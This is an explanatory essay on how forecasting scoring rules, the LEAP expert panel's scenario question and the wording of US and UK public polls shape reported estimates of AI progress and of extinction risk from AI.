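Even when a result will be known, the usual scoring rule barely distinguishes between small probabilities. Karger and colleagues give the Brier score as 2 × (1 − f)², where f is the probability the forecaster gave to what happened. A score of 0 is perfect and 2 is the worst. If a disaster happens that one person had rated at 0.1% and another at 0.0001%, their scores are 1.996 and 1.999996, almost identical, although the first person thought it a thousand times more likely. Karger and colleagues prefer a logarithmic score, ln(f), which gives −6.9 and −13.8. Anyone who had answered zero would score minus infinity, which no later score could offset.

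For questions that nobody will be able to score, researchers can ask for beliefs without offering a reward, but then respondents have no financial reason to think hard. Researchers can also reward people for agreeing with each other. Lehmann describes an early version, a computer game in which two players label the same picture and earn points if their labels match. But a player who recognises an Iberian lynx should type only "lynx", because the other player probably won't know the species. The game rewards guessing the common answer, so special knowledge goes unused.

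Reciprocal scoring, which Karger and co-authors proposed in 2021, is meant to reduce this problem. The researcher randomly divides good forecasters into two teams, and each team predicts the other's median answer. Forecasters learn their scores within days, even when the question is about 2100. If each team expects the other to study the evidence carefully, it should do best by doing the same. Karger and colleagues acknowledge that teams could win in other ways, such as colluding or settling on a lazy guess that everyone can anticipate, so the organisers need rules that make such strategies impractical.

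In the first test of reciprocal scoring, researchers randomly assigned 1,284 people recruited online to answer ten forecasting tasks with no reward for accuracy, with payment for accuracy, or with reciprocal scoring. Reciprocal scoring made forecasts significantly more accurate than offering no reward. But people in that group predicted the answers of a separate team of superforecasters, rather than those of people like themselves. Lehmann points out that they may have assumed superforecasters would be close to the truth, in which case trying to match them was much the same as trying to be right. The trial is therefore weaker evidence for the full method, in which two similar groups predict each other. It also provides little evidence about forecasts of extinction, where it is unclear whether superforecasters are close to the truth.

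Using groups doesn't remove the temptation to predict other people's opinions instead of what will happen. Suppose an AI expert has unpublished evidence that persuades her the risk of extinction is 20%, but she expects the other team's median to be 3%. She will score best by answering 3%. Errors that both teams share are even harder to detect. If the percentage format leads everyone to say 5% when they would otherwise say 0.01%, each team will correctly predict the other's 5% and earn full marks.

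This temptation largely doesn't affect the tournament's main results, which are participants' own probabilities, because the organisers paid nothing for those. The organisers did pay for predictions of others' answers, which may have led participants to think harder about their own.

### The dispute over LEAP's scenario question

Questions about AI progress raise a similar problem. People in 2030 may disagree about whether progress has been slow or rapid, so a direct question about its speed would have no clear result to score forecasts against. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) introduced a panel of 339 experts, known as LEAP, and included a question that could be scored. Respondents read descriptions of slow, moderate and rapid progress, then forecast what percentage of LEAP panellists would choose each as the best match for actual progress at the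 end of 2030.

The average expert forecast was 23% for rapid progress and 28% for slow. When the Forecasting Research Institute published the results in November 2025, it described the 23% as the chance of rapid progress. Readers objected that respondents had predicted a share of votes rather than a probability. A pollster who expects a candidate to win 55% of the vote may think the candidate's chance of winning is 90%.

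Suppose a forecaster sees a 25% chance of rapid progress. She expects 90% of the panel to choose "rapid" if it happens and 10% to choose it mistakenly if it doesn't. Her expected share is:

(25% × 90%) + (75% × 10%) = 30%

LEAP scored this question by squared error, which makes 30% her best answer. If it had scored by simple distance from the result, her best answer would have been 10%, the share she expects in the likelier case. Few people would work this out in the middle of a long survey. Some probably gave their own probability of rapid progress instead, and at least one superforecaster later said he had misread the question.

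If every respondent had understood the question and expected the panel to be right nine times in ten, an average answer of 23% would imply about a 16% chance of rapid progress. If they had expected the panel to be unanimous and correct, the same answer would imply a 23% chance. Nobody can recover the respondents' actual estimate, because the survey didn't record what they expected of the panel or how they read the question.

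The institute accepted the criticism and by early December 2025 had corrected the report and its announcement, which now say that the average expert expects 23% of panellists to choose the rapid scenario. Its researchers defended asking about the panel, partly because it lets them reward accuracy and separates the group's likely verdict from one stubborn member's opinion. These are good reasons to include the question, but not to leave out the simpler one about each expert's own view. Critics suggested asking people for their own probability first and then for their prediction of the panel's answers, much as the tournament had done.

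They also objected to the choice of scenarios. Even the slow scenario has AI handling about half of the freelance software jobs that would take an experienced person eight hours, and household robots that can load a dishwasher in some homes. Respondents who expected much less by 2030 had no lower option. One of the report's authors replied that "best matching" covers such cases, and that some respondents thought the slow scenario had already arrived. Even so, a scale whose lowest point some people consider ambitious may lead them to expect more progress than they otherwise would.

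The misreporting matters less for estimates of catastrophic risk than for forecasts of AI progress. An earlier example combined Wave 9's medians for 2100 with a 25% chance of rapid progress, which gave an overall risk of 4%. Lowering that chance to 23% gives a risk of 3.8%, and lowering it to 16% gives 3.3%.

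## What the public is asked and what it answers

Most polls of the general public ask how concerned people are, not what probability they would give. Eileen Yam of the Pew Research Center gave part of the reason in an interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers advice organisation. She said AI is not at the front of most people's minds, so her team asks about broad attitudes and avoids technical terms. Her team often offers "Not sure" as an answer, and on some questions about a fifth of respondents choose it.

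Answers about concern are hard to compare with the experts' percentages, and polls also ask about different outcomes. Pollsters have asked about "the end of the human race", the destruction of humanity, a "catastrophic event" and threats to "human survival", and news reports often use one of these phrases in place of another.

### The wording of the newest polls

In September 2026, Quinnipiac University pollsters asked Americans: "How concerned are you that future AI systems could potentially threaten human survival?" *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that 38% were very concerned and 35% somewhat concerned, for a headline figure of 73%. The words "could", "potentially" and "threaten" each make it easier to express concern. Someone who thinks there is a 1-in-1,000 chance that AI endangers humanity, and who expects humanity to survive, can honestly answer "very concerned".

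*No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive* (Roser, 2026), an Our World in Data article, describes the 73% as the share of Americans who "believe there is a risk" to humanity's survival. But the 73% is the share who were concerned. Some of the 25% who were not concerned may also see a small risk, so the share who believe there is any risk is probably above 73%. The share who think extinction is likely is probably far lower.

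Roser's main comparison covers five US surveys on AI in general, and in all five, negative views outnumbered positive ones. In Pew's survey, 52% of respondents were more concerned than excited, 9% were more excited than concerned, and 37% chose the middle option. The Quinnipiac question about survival has no middle option, so people with mild or mixed feelings had to choose a side.

The polling company YouGov uses stronger wording, asking about the possibility that "AI will cause the end of the human race on Earth". In April 2023, 46% of Americans were very or somewhat concerned about this, and YouGov (2023) found 43% that November. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that by September 2026 the figure was 61% among liberals, up from 42% in 2023, and 44% among conservatives, almost unchanged from 45%. Both groups are well below Quinnipiac's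 73%. The "not sure" option explains only a little of the gap, since leaving out the 11% who were unsure in November 2023 would raise the 43% to 48%. Liberals and conservatives lived through the same three years of AI progress, so the split suggests that concern partly reflects politics, not just a judgement of the danger.

Politico instead asked how large the risk is, in a poll of 2,064 US adults that the research firm Public First conducted in mid-September 2026. The Blaze's *Most think AI could do this to humanity* (2026) reports that 17% thought AI would almost certainly destroy humanity, 20% saw a significant risk and 26% a moderate one. A Russian news report, 72news.ru's *Опрос Politico показал опасения американцев перед искусственным интеллектом*, gives the rest of the scale, with 15% seeing a very small risk and 7% none. These answers are closer to probabilities, but one person may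 use "moderate" to mean 2% and another to mean 40%.

Politico added up the top three answers and wrote that 63% of Americans say AI "could destroy humanity one day". Taken literally, "could" also covers people who see a very small risk, which would raise the figure to 78%. Other outlets described the outcome differently. Common Dreams' *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity* describes a risk that AI could "wipe out human society", while Talking Points Memo's *AI Isn’t Conscious But Are Its Feelings Getting Hurt?* describes the odds of extinction, the only one of these outcomes that is necessarily permanent. 72news.ru seems to have confused two questions, since it says that 47.7% of Americans see such risks, which matches the 48% who wanted to pause AI development.

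Few pollsters have directly asked in recent polls whether extinction is likely. The magazine The Argument asked 3,008 registered voters from late May to early June 2026, and 27% said it was likely (Jain, 2026, *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*).

Some questions don't mention the end of humanity. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) found that most Americans worry about AI models acting on their own to harm people. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) reports how many people call "AI risks" very serious, without specifying the risks. The campaign group PauseAI lists a YouGov poll in which 83% of US voters said AI could accidentally cause a "catastrophic event". Those voters may have been thinking of anything from a train crash to hundreds of millions of deaths.

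| Poll of Americans | Outcome | What people rated | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quinnipiac University Poll, September 2026 | AI could potentially threaten human survival | Concern | 73% very or somewhat concerned |
| YouGov, September 2026 | AI causes the end of humanity | Concern | 61% of liberals, 44% of conservatives |
| Politico and Public First, September 2026 | AI destroys humanity | Size of the risk | 63% moderate or greater |
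| Jain, May–June 2026 | Humanity goes extinct because of AI | Likelihood | 27% likely |
| YouGov, September 2026 | "AI risks" | Seriousness | 53% of Democrats, 29% of Republicans say very serious |

The share falls from nearly three-quarters in the first row to about a quarter in the fourth. The different questions are a much more plausible explanation than a change of opinion that large in under four months. The September polls followed public warnings from current and former employees of the AI company Anthropic, so opinion may also have shifted over the summer.

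Roser left out polls of opt-in online panels, which anyone can join, because they can be badly biased. In one such poll, 20% of Americans under 30 agreed that the Holocaust is a myth, compared with 3% when Pew asked the same question of a randomly recruited panel. YouGov uses an opt-in panel. Weighting can correct for too many young or educated respondents, but not for people who click without reading. Those people most inflate the measured support for rare opinions.

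### Polls that ask for a likelihood

Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, asked about likelihood twice in 2023, and the two polls gave very different impressions. In April, it polled 2,444 US adults, who answered in words. An estimated 9% thought extinction from AI was at least moderately likely within 10 years, and 22% thought so for the next 50 years. In the same poll, 66% called the outcome "not at all likely".

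In June, Rethink Priorities asked 2,407 adults for the percentage chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100. The mean was 26% and the median 15%. The most common answer was about 1%, and an estimated 13% of people would answer exactly zero.

The later deadline can explain only part of this difference. Many people who would say "not at all likely" must also be willing to write down a number above zero, and for some of them it may be 5% or 10%. This fits the odds experiment in the previous section, where the answer format greatly changed the public's estimates. Rethink Priorities warns that respondents may not grasp what different probabilities imply, and it recommends showing the whole distribution instead of one average. A headline could have accurately reported either the average estimate, a 26% chance of extinction, or the most common answer, 1%.

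The June poll was mainly about a statement from the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. An estimated 59% agreed and 26% disagreed. People can agree with the statement without thinking extinction is likely, since someone who puts the chance at 1% still has good reason to want governments to reduce it.

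PauseAI, which campaigns for a halt to AI development, reports that in polling by Public First, the British public put the chance of extinction from AI at 9%, and about half were very or somewhat worried about it. PauseAI doesn't specify a time frame for the 9% or whether it is a mean or a median. If it is a mean, the typical answer could be much lower.

### Why high concern and a low probability can both be sincere

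People interpret questions about concern in two ways. Some consider only how bad the outcome would be, and almost everyone thinks the end of humanity would be very bad. Others also consider how likely it is, but they can still be very concerned when the probability is low. The lifetime chance of dying in a car accident is about 1 in 100, and people who know this wear seat belts and worry when their children start to drive. Someone who thinks there is a 1% chance that AI kills everyone sees about the same risk to their own life, except that everyone they know would die too.

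The deaths alone are reason enough for this kind of concern, whether or not the harm is permanent. That is true even for the majority in Schubert and colleagues' experiments who didn't find extinction uniquely bad. The 73% is therefore no evidence that the public shares the philosophers' reasons for fearing existential catastrophe.

People can also think an outcome likely without being very concerned. In a second poll in April 2023, YouGov asked 1,000 Americans about both concern and likelihood for nine possible causes of human extinction. It asked about concern only if people had not called the cause impossible. The results for six of them were:

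| Cause of human extinction | Very or somewhat concerned | At least somewhat likely |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons | 66% | 70% |
| World war | 66% | 67% |
| AI | 46% | 44% |
| Act of God | 42% | 62% |
| Inability to have children | 31% | 36% |
| Alien invasion | 25% | 25% |

Concern is not a good stand-in for likelihood, as the answers about an act of God show, even though the two figures are almost equal for AI. Many religious people may expect God to end the world but see no reason to be troubled by it, or think they can do nothing about it. Concern seems to depend partly on whether people think an outcome is bad and preventable.

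In the same poll, before mentioning any particular cause, YouGov asked how concerned people were about the end of the human race, and only 43% were at least somewhat concerned. Yet 66% were concerned about nuclear weapons causing it. These answers are inconsistent, because anyone worried that nuclear weapons will end humanity should be at least as worried about humanity ending. YouGov attributes this to the conjunction fallacy, in which added detail makes an event seem more likely. The same thing may have happened when AI Impacts asked researchers about losing control of AI. In March 2026, YouGov found that 41% of Americans were concerned that "a technology" would end the human race. A question that named AI might have produced a higher figure that month for the same reason.

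In Rethink Priorities' June 2023 poll, the median estimate of the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 was 15%, but an estimated 68% of Americans worried "only a little bit" or not at all about AI's negative effects in their daily lives.

### No recent poll on both catastrophe and extinction

No poll published since the start of 2025 appears to have asked the same members of the public about both a recoverable AI catastrophe and extinction, so the gap between the public's estimates of the two is unknown. LEAP did not ask its public group about extinction. The college graduates in Karger's earlier survey answered questions about both, but the answer format affected their estimates too much for the ratio between them to be very informative.

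Another Quinnipiac question gives a hint about what people have in mind. It asked whether they were more concerned about humans using AI to harm humanity or autonomous AI agents doing so, and 52% chose humans while 33% chose AI agents. Misuse by terrorists or governments might more often leave survivors who could rebuild, since no hostile AI would remain in control. But Quinnipiac didn't ask how much harm people expected from either, so the majority may be thinking of fraud, war or the end of the world.

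A better poll could ask how likely AI is to kill at least a tenth of humanity and how likely it is to kill everyone, using the same deadline and answer scale for both questions. It would also need a third question about the handover, which none of the polls in the table clearly covers.

### Prompted and unprompted answers

All these polls bring up the idea of an AI disaster themselves. In the summer of 2024, Rethink Priorities instead asked 1,452 British adults to list, without prompting, three things "most likely to lead to the extinction of humanity in the next 100 years". An estimated 9% of the public would name AI. When YouGov let the British public choose up to three causes from a list in 2023, about 17% chose AI.

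| Cause | Chosen from YouGov's list, 2023 | Named unprompted, 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear war or weapons | 55% | 42% |
| Climate change | 38% | 58% |
| Pandemics | 29% | 37% |
| Asteroids and other cosmic events | 20% | 25% |
| AI | 17% | 9% |

The fall for AI is larger than it looks because most figures should have gone up in the unprompted survey, where nearly everyone gave three answers. People choosing from the list picked about two on average. If AI had risen in proportion to pandemics, about 22% would have named it. Nuclear weapons also fell, but many people wrote "war", which the researchers counted separately. Together, war and weapons of mass destruction reached 75%.

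Rethink Priorities offers two tentative explanations. People may not think of AI on their own but find it plausible when they see it on a pollster's list, in which case the list partly creates the opinion being measured. Or they may think of AI but leave it out because it sounds silly, until seeing it on the list reassures them. The unprompted figure would then understate how common the belief already is. The first explanation is somewhat more likely, because respondents typed their answers into an online form and had no interviewer to feel embarrassed in front of.

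Neither format measures how likely people think extinction is. A person who sees almost no chance of it this century still has to name three causes, and each cause they name leaves fewer answers for the others. Supporters of the right-wing party Reform UK tended to mention AI most, possibly because fewer of them named climate change.

Unprompted answers are a better guide to what people will raise with a politician or consider when they vote. In Jain's poll, 6% of voters put AI among their two most important issues. About nine in ten of those who thought extinction from AI likely left AI out, and they made up a quarter of all voters. A voter can care about extinction and still put the cost of living and healthcare first, though the headline describes this group as people who "don't care".

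When Americans rank AI high among their fears, they usually have more familiar harms in mind. Marketplace's *AI is high on the list of what Americans fear most* (2026) reports that in Chapman University's annual survey, AI harming the political process came third and AI hurting the economy seventh.

These priorities could change quickly. The Existential Risk Observatory, a group that tries to raise awareness of existential risks, found that about 7% of Americans named AI unprompted as a possible cause of extinction. PauseAI reports that awareness in the US later rose to 15%. Jain compares AI to abortion, where polls taken before the Supreme Court overturned *Roe v. Wade* gave little sign of how strongly voters would react.
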